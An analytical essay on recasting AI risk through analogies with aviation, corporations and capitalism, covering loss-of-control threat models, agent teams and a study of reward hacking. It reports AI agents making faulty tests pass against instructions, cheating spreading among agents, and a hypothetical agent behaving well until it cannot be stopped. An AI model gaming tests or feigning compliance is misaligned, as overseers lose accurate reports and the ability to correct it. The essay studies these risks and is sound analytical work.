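# Recasting AI risk as an existing problem: what the comparisons with corporations, bureaucracies, capitalism and nuclear weapons preserve and what they drop

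## How to test a comparison between AI and an older problem

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) raises concerns that range from fraud and cyberattacks to loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Many people who have to judge these dangers do not work with the technology, so they compare it to something they already know. Calling AI "just better algorithms" groups it with other software, where business goes on as usual and ordinary product rules apply, while likening it to nuclear weapons groups it with technologies that states race to build and try to keep from others. *AI is Like…*, a 2023 survey by the researcher Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI, lists both comparisons. People who accept either one have largely decided how worried to be before they look at any particular danger.

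Recasting AI risk means describing it as an instance of a familiar problem and drawing conclusions from that problem. The familiar problem is the source of the comparison, and advanced AI is the target. Whether a recasting helps depends on the harm in question, so it needs a threat model, which is a stated chain of causes that would lead to a particular harm. In one threat model, a criminal steals an AI model and uses it to write malware. In another, an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a task, instead of only answering a question) works around its operator's restrictions, and the operator cannot shut it down. A comparison with burglary is somewhat useful for understanding the theft, but of very little use for understanding the runaway agent.

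### When a similarity supports a conclusion

An argument by analogy has a simple form. The source resembles the target in some known respects, the source has a further feature, and so the target plausibly has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way for life on other planets: they orbit the sun as Earth does, they turn on an axis and several have moons, so they may have inhabitants as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's case to introduce the work of the philosopher Mary Hesse, who in 1966 set such arguments out in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. Features that appear in both columns make up the positive analogy. Known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy holds those features of the source whose counterpart in the target nobody has yet established, and the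 conclusion of the argument always comes from there. (The three labels are older than Hesse's table; John Maynard Keynes introduced them in 1921.)

Counting the matches and subtracting the differences is a poor way to test a comparison, as Peter Achinstein showed in 1964. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour turn up in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do so. Some matches count against the conclusion. The microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes lend some support to the idea of simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but cold hinders life, so present-day Mars is the less likely of the two to support it.

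Hesse therefore asked for a causal connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. She also ruled out analogies that fail on an essential point. Physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, and in Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. But which points are essential depends on what the analogy is for. Paul Bartha's 2010 account deals with this by starting from the particular argument. An advocate must first explain how the shared features produce the conclusion in the source. That explanation shows which features are critical, and the argument fails if the target is known to lack one of them.

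John Norton argues that whether an analogy is good depends on facts specific to the two things compared, and that no general template can separate good analogies from bad ones. His objection counts against any rule that judges a comparison by its form alone, but it allows for a procedure that only identifies which facts to check.

### The test and the features it checks

Applied to AI, Hesse's and Bartha's requirements come down to four steps.

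1. Write the threat model as a chain of causes, with one link for each thing that has to happen.
2. Mark the features that each link needs, and those that any proposed remedy needs in order to break it.
3. Check whether the source has those features, and whether AI has them as well.
4. Keep only the conclusions whose links survive.

Step 3 runs in both directions because either problem may have a relevant feature that the other lacks. A dishonest clerk resembles a misbehaving AI agent in several ways but cannot make ten thousand copies of himself, so experience with clerks doesn't help us assess any link that involves copying. Features that only the older problem has are harder to spot. Many old safeguards work because someone inside the organisation refuses an order or calls a journalist, and nobody wrote that dependence down because every organisation had people in it.

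Seven features come up repeatedly. The last column of the table describes them for civil aviation, which the worked example below compares with AI.

| Feature | Meaning | Civil aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | How fast one mind or system can take steps that must follow one another; adding workers does not raise it | Designers and regulators work at human pace |
| Copyability | Whoever holds a trained AI system can duplicate it exactly, with its skills and faults, for the price of the hardware to run it | A fleet shares one design, but a factory must build every aircraft |
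| Human staff | The people through whom an organisation must act, who can refuse, leak, tire, quit or face punishment | Pilots, mechanics and controllers |
| Generality | One system can take on many unlike tasks, including some that its developer never listed | Each system has a stated function |
| Goals of its own | The system steers towards outcomes that neither its developer nor its user chose | None in the aircraft |
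| Physical footprint | The buildings, machines and materials an activity needs, which outsiders can find and inspect | Large and easy to see |
| Capacity for self-improvement | The system can do part of the work of building a more capable successor | None |

The entries for AI are less settled than those for aircraft, and some depend on the link. Training a leading model takes a great deal of compute (specialised chips and processing time), and data centres full of chips are hard to hide. The finished model is a file of numbers, its model weights, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run it. The physical footprint is therefore large in a threat model about training and small in one about a stolen file. Whether a given AI system has goals of its own is often disputed, so that row belongs to what Hesse calls the neutral analogy, and a conclusion that depends on it should stay conditional.

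### Civil aviation as a worked example

One example threat model has four links. First, a developer releases an AI agent with a fault nobody has noticed. Second, the fault causes small failures at a few customers. Third, those customers keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit. Fourth, the same fault causes a serious accident elsewhere.

Incident reporting breaks the chain at the point where customers stay silent. It works only if small failures come before large ones, the people who see them can safely report them, and other users of the same design can act on the warning. Aviation meets all three conditions. Airlines and regulators search operational data for the events that precede accidents, and EU Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of people who report and the removal of identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths*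 (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of AI systems to report incidents. The case for reporting is stronger for AI because copies of a model have identical weights, while aircraft of the same type differ in wear and maintenance. A fault in one copy is therefore present in every copy, and a single good report can warn every user.

The method also needs the institutions that support it. In aviation the airline, the regulator and the accident investigator are separate bodies, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats that separation as indispensable because without it, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the existing AI incident databases were inspired by aviation, but they have no comparable investigators and cover many industries at once. One includes both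 a patrol robot that warded off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that gave diet advice to people with eating disorders. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments could build what is missing, so its absence doesn't count against the comparison itself.

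The comparison with aviation is weaker under a different threat model, in which the agent has goals of its own and behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. There would then be no small failures to report, so aviation's record is no reason to worry less about that danger.

Certification acts earlier, by keeping a faulty system from being released, but the comparison is much weaker here. Before an aircraft carries passengers, its maker sets requirements for the whole aircraft, then for each system, then for each component, and shows at every level that the lower requirements cover the higher ones. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* where this procedure fails for machine learning. Conventional methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design. But a neural network acquires its behaviour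 from data, and nobody can trace its thousands of weights back to the requirements they serve. Engineers also normally list the ways a component can fail and work out the effect of each, but with a trained network they may be unable to identify the possible failures.

The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Each new version of a learned system needs its own assurance, which limits how often a developer can update it. No one can qualify each version of a learning system, and the FAA treats this as a research problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the same conflict for developers, whose machine-learning teams go through repeated rounds of data work and retraining, while aviation standards call for documents at fixed stages.

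Certification can still be useful for AI. The FAA expects its existing regulations, which require that equipment perform its intended function and that its failures stay within acceptable limits, to remain adequate for learned systems, but it finds the guidance on how to prove compliance inadequate. The latest standard for airborne collision avoidance already uses risk models that came out of machine learning, but a collision-avoidance system has one job. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, wants evidence that an AI system performs its intended function within a "declared operational domain", and suggests that authorities ask what the system should not be used for. The developer of a general AI agent that both drafts contracts and runs a company's servers has no comparable domain to declare. Generality weakens the comparison as much as opacity does, and better tools for explaining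 neural networks would not solve the problem of generality.

### Borrowing, ranking and denying

How similar two problems must be depends on what the comparison is for. The reporting example borrows a method, so the problems need to match only at the link where the method works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is also careful about what it borrows. It draws a lesson about transparency from oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented critical data, but disclaims any suggestion that AI companies share their motives. Sophia Hatz argues in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) that some uses of an analogy need less similarity than directly transferring a policy does.

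Other people use a comparison to rank priorities. An official who thinks of AI as the new electricity will focus on jobs and income distribution, while one who compares it to nuclear weapons will focus on rival states. This ranking assumes that the harms from AI are similar in size and speed to those of the older problem, but two problems can be of the same kind and still differ in both.

The most ambitious use of a comparison is to claim that AI risk is nothing more than an old problem. For that to be true, every step in every serious threat model must have a counterpart in the older problem, so a single step without one refutes the claim. A method borrowed from the older problem may still work despite the same gap. A list of differences between AI and aircraft is therefore a fair reply to someone who says that aviation shows AI to be under control, but a poor reply to someone who wants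 a reporting scheme like aviation's.

### How comparisons enter policy

Maas's survey covers 55 analogies and distinguishes five points at which they influence what governments do. First, they affect which technologies people invent. Soviet ideologues of the 1950s rejected the comparison of minds to machines, and Soviet researchers turned towards the management of large systems, while the United States later spent $1 billion on a programme for "machines that think". Analogies also affect which academic disciplines study a technology and which of its effects reach the political agenda. Once policymaking has begun, they influence which remedies officials choose. Officials who regard AI systems as products, for example, turn to product-safety law, which Maas faults for missing risks that arise during development. Finally, analogies affect court rulings. US law shields search engines from liability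 for much of what other people publish, so a judge who likens a chatbot to a search engine may be more likely to protect its maker than one who sees it as an author.

Maas would have policymakers ask which features a metaphor emphasizes, which it hides, and what other metaphor they could have chosen, rather than look for the correct one. His evidence is mostly case histories, in which it is hard to separate the effect of a word from the interests of the people who used it. For example, the US military's talk of "cyberspace" as a domain of war supported the creation of a Cyber Command, but the military had other reasons to want one. Experiments on metaphor can isolate the effect of wording better. Little research covers the vocabulary of AI safety in particular. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, an overview of recent studies, found no academic analysis of terms such as "guardrails"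 and "alignment" as metaphors.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a more sweeping criticism. It describes an "analogy trap" in which lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform, infrastructure or a general-purpose technology (one that, like electricity, is used across the whole economy and changes it over decades). In its reading, the EU's AI Act mixes several of these models, with safety checks taken from product law, risk tiers based on the sector of use, and disclosure duties like those for online intermediaries. The paper argues that all such models fail because they assume AI is a tool in somebody's hands. It proposes instead to count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily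 bypass it.

The diagnosis fits certification, which does assume that engineers can specify an object's risks in advance. But it fits incident reporting badly, because a reporting scheme works whether people regard the faulty system as a tool or as an actor. The criterion for an actor is also very broad. One of the paper's examples is a fraud-detection system whose output leads a bank to freeze an account, and such a system needs neither general abilities nor goals of its own. A regulator therefore learns little about loss of control from knowing that a system counts as an actor.

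The FAA takes the opposite approach. In its roadmap, it instructs engineers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, on the ground that personifying a system makes it unclear who is responsible for it. The agency says AI can perform the functions of an autopilot but cannot be a copilot. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would reply that they attribute no personhood to AI, and that the law came to treat corporations as actors for practical reasons, without supposing that they had minds. That reply is itself a comparison with corporations, and it leaves out a corporation's directors and employees, whom a court can question and punish.

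## Corporations as slow artificial intelligences

A corporation is an artificial entity that owns property, signs contracts and outlives its founders. For this reason, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017. He dated their arrival to between 1553 and 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act let anyone register a company for a fee. Founders had previously needed a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

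In Stross's account, a company has a declared goal, such as making cars or selling insurance, and an undeclared goal of bringing in revenue. Without revenue it goes bankrupt or is taken over by a larger company, so when the declared goal stops making money, it looks for other sources of revenue. Stross likened this to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them. His main example was the car industry, which lobbied for laws and town plans that suited cars and hurt buses and trams. Together with oil, road building and insurance, it forms a system that unintentionally kills about 1.25 million people a year.

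The computer scientist Danny Hillis had already made a similar argument about design in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015). People built governments and corporations to serve them, but designed them imperfectly, and the organisations developed goals that no longer matched the designers' intentions. In *Emergences* (2019), Hillis argued that nobody can correct this because of Ashby's law of requisite variety. This principle from the study of control systems holds that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. A large company has far more states than any one person, so on this view neither its chief executive nor its shareholders control it. But Ashby's law mainly limits how precisely someone can steer a company. Stopping one takes much less control, and a court can wind up a company without understanding most of what it does.

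Stross offered his comparison as a replacement for worries about future AI. He saw little evidence that self-directed machines would arrive soon, and he thought the belief in runaway self-improvement was a religion in disguise. Boing Boing, a website that reported on his talk, agreed that technology billionaires who fear rogue AI are projecting their fear of their own businesses onto computers, and said the writer Ted Chiang shared this view. In 2015, Hillis accepted that thinking machines would be like organisations "only more so", and that designing human values into them was a hard and important problem. By 2019 he was arguing that people should learn to control corporations first, because they are the example that already exists.

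In the same discussion, the psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that people became healthier and had fewer accidents after industrialisation produced these superhuman agents. Hillis replied that the outcome depends on the balance of power, and that technology was tipping it towards corporations.

### What an organisation does better than a person

How useful the comparison is depends heavily on the threat model. In one, a company sets its AI agents a measurable target such as revenue, and they meet it in ways that gradually harm outsiders. Corporate history has many such cases, so the comparison is a good guide to this threat. In the other, an AI system with its own goals gains money, computers and influence faster than people can respond, until they lose control of it. The comparison is much less useful here because this would take abilities that corporations mostly lack.

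| Feature | Corporation | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | No faster than its people, and usually slower | Can exceed human speed |
| Copyability | Has to hire and train each new employee | Exact copies for the price of the hardware |
| Human staff | Needed for most decisions, though automation is reducing their number | None needed inside the system |
| Generality | As broad as the skills it can hire | Broad, and growing |
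| Goals of its own | Revenue, diluted by the private interests of managers and owners | Disputed |
| Physical footprint | Premises, bank accounts and a registered address | Large for training, small for a stolen file |
| Capacity for self-improvement | Can reorganise its staff but cannot redesign their minds | Can help to build a more capable successor |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could be superintelligent, or far more capable than people: it could think faster, combine many minds, or think better thoughts. According to the explainer site AISafety.info, corporations come closest to the second, and they do well at tasks that can be split into pieces one person can handle. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one engineer could, but ten thousand average physicists working together would probably not have found general relativity.

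The limit is clearer in games. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team that discussed its moves and voted on them over the internet. Corporate strategy seems more like these games than like aircraft design, since a board often plans no better than its cleverest member would.

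Adding people to a corporation does little to improve its best ideas. Suppose each person proposes one idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten ideas will average about 115, the best of 100 about 125 and the best of 1,000 about 132. Going from one person to ten gains 15 points, and the next 990 people add only 17. This calculation overstates the gain, because it assumes that people think independently and that managers always recognise the best idea. In 2016, commentators thought the Go program AlphaGo had made a mistake in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. A committee of human experts would probably have rejected the move, which turned out to be crucial to AlphaGo's victory.

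Size also does not make an organisation quick. A thousand clerks can process a thousand forms in the time one clerk takes to process one, but each form still takes just as long. Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work done per hour, from latency, the delay before any one result. Companies have superhuman throughput, but their latency is usually worse than an individual's because decisions have to pass through several people. This slowness is one reason governments can regulate them at all. An AI system could combine high throughput with very low latency, and regulators have no experience of an opponent like that.

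Coordination makes growth harder still. A staff of n has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of employees who may need to coordinate. That is 499,500 pairs for a staff of 1,000 and 1,999,000 for a staff of 2,000, so doubling the workforce roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Companies avoid most of these conversations with hierarchies and written plans, which lose information and take time. Copies of an AI agent face the same problem, because they start with the same weights but don't automatically have the information the others have received since starting their tasks.

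### Companies need people who go along with them

A company acts through people, who have interests of their own. A manager may turn down a profitable crime because the company would keep the profit and the manager would go to prison. Tobacco companies did great harm for money, but even their directors would have balked at a plan that killed themselves and their families. Companies also deal with rivals, customers and governments made up of people who think at the same speed as their own staff. A takeover by an AI system does not need willing employees or directors who are unafraid of the courts, so the restraint that human staff provide is no reason to expect restraint from AI.

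Both Stross and Hillis noticed that companies are losing this feature. Stross said that companies relied entirely on human employees for a century and a half, but now keep each one only until software can do the job more efficiently. Hillis said that an employee could once ignore a senseless or unkind policy to help a customer, but now the policy is part of the software and the employee cannot help even if he wants to. As a company automates more of its work, it becomes a better model of AI, and its past good behaviour becomes a weaker guide to how it will behave in future.

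### Is a precedent a reassurance?

Critics have named several problems with the slogan "corporations are superintelligences". The "noncentral fallacy" is applying a word to an atypical case so that listeners react as they would to a typical one. In "reference class tennis", each side picks the group of past cases that suits it and rejects the other's. "Precedented therefore harmless" means inferring that something must be safe because people have survived a milder version of it. A kitchen fire and a supernova both give off heat, but surviving kitchen fires doesn't show that people could survive a supernova. Critics also object that it changes the subject to say corporations are the real danger without showing that superintelligent AI is harmless or unlikely.

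This last charge does not apply to Stross, because he did argue that self-directed AI was unlikely to come soon. That premise now looks weak, since by 2026 AI agents were working for days on projects with hardly any human direction. Some appeals to precedent are also sound. If an older harm and a newer one come about through the same steps, a good record of handling the older one is evidence about the newer one. For the slow harms of profit-seeking, that evidence is fairly strong.

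In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) tested the standard argument that AI threatens human survival by applying it to corporations. The argument has three steps: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals; those goals will probably be terrible for people; and such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power. Grace replaced "AI system" with "corporation" almost throughout, and nearly every sentence still seemed to hold. Corporations pursue goals, nobody knows how to give them exactly the right ones, and they can do things that no individual can. But few people expect corporations to end humanity, so the argument appears to prove too much.

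Grace anticipated the obvious answers, which are that corporations consist of people, are not clever enough or do not act consistently enough. If those are the reasons corporations have not destroyed the world, she replied, then the argument about AI has to include them. She is right, and her point improves the argument more than it refutes it. A version based on serial speed, copying and the lack of human staff does not apply to corporations, but its defenders also have to show how much speed and how many copies a takeover would need, and that future systems will have them. Grace regards catastrophe from AI as a reasonable concern but sees no case for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

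Another reply questions her choice of example. The most powerful human organisations are governments, and their record is much worse. Governments built nuclear arsenals and came close to using them several times, and some have seized great power and harmed millions of people disastrously. Corporations may look tame because governments supervise them and would never let them keep nuclear weapons. The East India Company, a trading corporation that had its own army and ruled much of India, supports this idea. When the roboticist Rodney Brooks brought it up in the 2019 discussion, Hillis said that it "did some pretty inhuman things".

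The record of governments is not conclusive either, because no government has ruled everyone or lasted forever, and many answer to their citizens in a way that companies do not. The reply does show that the good behaviour of corporations depends partly on stronger organisations around them. Anyone who takes comfort from the reply would have to show that something equally strong will have power over advanced AI.

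### Teams of AI agents at work

By 2026 developers were running AI agents in large teams that resembled companies, so the comparison can be checked against them. In August 2026 dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They rewrote Andrew Wiles's 1995 argument in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. The proof took 11 days and has 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

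The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, a problem familiar to managers. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, and its collaborators. The platform keeps all the statements in one shared graph of their dependencies, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. A shared record like this makes coordination much easier, because 2,000 agents need only 2,000 connections to the record instead of 1,999,000 connections between pairs of agents.

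The platform also got round a limit on serial speed. It checks each proof against only the statements on which that proof relies, so an agent can finish a late step before anyone has proved the earlier ones. A team at Tsinghua University in China, working on a different theorem, has published figures that show the size of this limit. The longest chain of dependent statements was 458 steps in a network of 30,298, according to a newspaper report on the project, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026). If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it relied on, even an unlimited workforce could work at most about 66 times faster than a single worker. The team's method of running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times faster.

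The agents also duplicated work, as large organisations do. About 40% of the theorem statements they wrote are exact duplicates of one in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. A human project at Imperial College London, funded from 2024 to 2029, is writing more general mathematics that other people can read and reuse. Its leader, Kevin Buzzard, told Anthropic that the agents' result was an extraordinary achievement. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports him as adding that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from it.

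In October the company Axiom Math finished formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, names 31 human contributors and reports a problem in one published argument, which the team avoided by taking another route.

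Companies excel at tasks like checking a known proof, because the work divides into thousands of pieces and a machine can verify each one. Both projects show that teams of agents share this strength and do such work much faster than people. The projects are weaker evidence of how agents would perform at strategy or persuasion, where the work is harder to divide and no program can certify the answer.

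### Ten reviewers or one reviewer ten times

Organisations catch mistakes by having several people check the same work. If ten reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten miss a given fault is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the reviewers are ten identical copies of an AI model that all miss the same 20% of faults, the last nine reviews catch nothing that the first one missed.

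Real teams fall somewhere in between. Human reviewers share training and habits, so their mistakes overlap, while AI copies may see different material or try different approaches, so they can catch each other's mistakes. During the Fermat project, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation, and decided to post a correction. But even a small shared weakness limits how far adding copies can reduce the error rate. If the model misses the same 5% of faults in every setting, then ten copies, or a thousand, will miss at least 5%. For ten copies, that is roughly 500,000 times the figure for independent reviewers. Anthropic used Lean to check every proof, and then a separately written program to check them all again, rather than relying on agreement among its agents.

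### How cheating spreads through a team

A company can behave worse than the people in it, because employees copy what their colleagues get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested whether AI agents do the same. The experiments used 20,111 agents, most of them running one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

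When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to being in a team. The sentence stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the 68 lone agents who received it, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team agents who did not receive it. The team itself mattered once somebody had cheated successfully, since 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

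Catching cheats often failed to stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record carried no verdict on the cheat, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid suggests two explanations, which may both be true: the "accepted" label acts as permission, and the record shows agents a method that works.

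Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the results do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

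The comparison with companies holds up well in predicting that testing agents one at a time will miss misconduct that appears only in groups, and that what an organisation accepts matters more than its rules. It is a less reliable guide to fixing the problem, because a company that wants to change its culture has to retrain or replace people who remember the old one, while an operator can start a new agent without the old conversation. Agents that had seen cheating accepted went on to cheat on 70% of new problems within the same conversation. When new agents took over with only the earlier agents' written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that took over from colleagues who had seen no cheating.

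### What company law can teach

If a company causes harm through its AI agents, the law on fraud, negligence and directors' duties applies to it directly, and no analogy is necessary. The comparison is useful for arrangements that company law developed and AI does not yet have, such as a public register. The 1844 Act created a register of companies, and victims could use a similar one for AI agents to find out who is responsible for a system. It would have to list operators rather than individual agents, because an operator can start a thousand copies of an agent faster than it could register them.

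Outside auditing is also worth borrowing from corporations, but AI auditors need to meet a stricter standard of independence. An accountant from another firm is usually independent enough, whereas an AI auditor from another firm may run on the same model as the agents it audits and so share their blind spots. Vaid's results also suggest that an audit should act on the shared record as well as on the offender. Adding a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid proposes accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. Nobody knows yet whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

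Corporations also show the risk of giving rights to artificial persons. In the 2019 discussion, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed to the US Supreme Court's ruling that corporations have a right to free speech, which lets them contribute to political campaigns. He also noted that large firms try to control the rules they operate under. If a legislature gave AI systems legal standing for convenience, it could find that standing hard to revoke.

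Personal punishment does not work on an AI agent, which has no career or savings to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the people who deploy it. Enforcement against a company can also be slow. A competition case can take years and still work, because the company is in the same place, under the same name, when the court rules. If the court dissolves the company, the bank freezes its accounts and the employees stop working. An order to shut down an AI system, however, takes effect only if the authorities can find every copy of its weights.

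## Capitalism as a system that optimises for the wrong goal

Some critics compare advanced AI with capitalism as a whole instead of with single firms. A court can dissolve a company, but its rivals will take over its customers, and they are under the same pressure to make money. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this comparison in a December 2017 BuzzFeed News essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Elon Musk had recently described an AI tasked with picking strawberries that ends up covering the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang replied that this machine does what every technology start-up wishes it could do, which is to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

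His argument has five steps:

1. The AI that people fear pursues one goal and ignores the harm it does to them.
2. Unchecked capitalism does the same. Companies chase growth and market share, and the market does not reward managers for asking whether they should.
3. Nothing about superintelligence requires such behaviour. The idea is so vague that the machine could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician that only proves theorems.
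4. Technology billionaires imagine a ruthless machine because they are ruthless themselves, so their fear is a projection.
5. The real danger is therefore capitalism, and above all the power of companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon.

One of Chiang's examples of ruthlessness was Uber, which persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings. He thought companies lacked "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what they are doing is a good idea. Governments have to restrain them, but had left the internet almost unregulated. The largest firms also avoided antitrust scrutiny because they dominated their markets without raising prices for consumers.

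### Why a resemblance cannot make a danger unreal

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 with *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepted that companies and future AI systems resemble each other, since both push relentlessly towards one measure and neglect everything else that people value, but he rejected the move to step 5. He pointed out that fusion power plants work much as stars do, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and that the power plants will never exist. The mathematician Olle Häggström made the objection more briefly in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (2018). Chiang had reasoned that because capitalism exists and superintelligent AI does not, only capitalism is a real danger, and Häggström called this a non sequitur.

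They are right about that step. The resemblance counts against Chiang's conclusion, because if capitalism does harm by pursuing one goal single-mindedly, an AI system that did the same would probably do harm too.

Alexander also attacked the diagnosis of projection. He described therapists who hear a patient say that her husband hates their children, decide that she unconsciously hates them herself, and later learn that the husband was abusing the children. The history was also wrong, because the worry about superintelligence came from Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up later.

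Step 3 deserves more attention than Alexander gave it, because exposing believers' psychology is fair criticism if their belief has no other support. The usual answer to step 3 is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. One of Alexander's readers applied this to Chiang's harmless mathematician, arguing that a powerful enough machine whose only goal was to prove theorems would turn the atoms of human bodies into more computing hardware. The example shows that an innocent goal doesn't guarantee safety, though it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine.

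Chiang's point about insight has a similar weakness. He found it odd that a machine could outthink everyone and never consider whether its plan was a good idea, but he also wrote that the people who run companies are capable of insight and that it makes little difference because capitalism does not reward them for using it. An AI system could likewise understand what people want and have no reason to act on it.

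### Chiang as a critic of capitalism

Other readers of Alexander's blog thought he had missed the point. They took Chiang to be arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous, and to be using AI only as a comparison. That argument is sound whether or not AI is a threat. The essay's ending supports this reading, because Chiang asked companies to recognise the consequences of their behaviour and did not ask anyone to abandon capitalism completely.

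But he also made a claim about AI, that nobody needs to worry about Google's AI research division, DeepMind. He gave a separate reason for this: the methods behind the Go program AlphaGo Zero were no use in the physical world, where a robot still could not walk into a kitchen and scramble eggs. That reason is weak now because the takeovers that researchers worry about would begin with software, so a robot's inability to cook is little evidence against them.

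Chiang's later remarks fit the charitable reading better. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* records that he told Klein in 2021 that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, excerpted in Werd I/O's *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, his doomsday scenario was "A.I.-supercharged corporations" that destroy the environment and the working class for their shareholders. In this version, capitalism uses AI rather than merely resembling it.

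### Markets as the route by which AI does harm

Paul Christiano had already turned that connection into a two-part threat model in *What failure looks like* (2019). He is an AI safety researcher who helped invent a standard method of training AI models using people's ratings of the models' answers.

The first part is about the gap between what people can measure and what they want. People can find out by trial and error which message will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is quick and easy to count, but they can't find out this way whether he should vote for her. Similarly, reducing the number of reported crimes is easier than preventing crime. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies for reaching any goal people can measure. Companies that use it to raise profits end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police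 forces end up creating a false sense of security. People correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for them to understand.

There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a time, and a country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Christiano wrote that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest. Someone who calls this an existing problem would therefore be correct at first, and could keep saying so until it was too late to do much about it.

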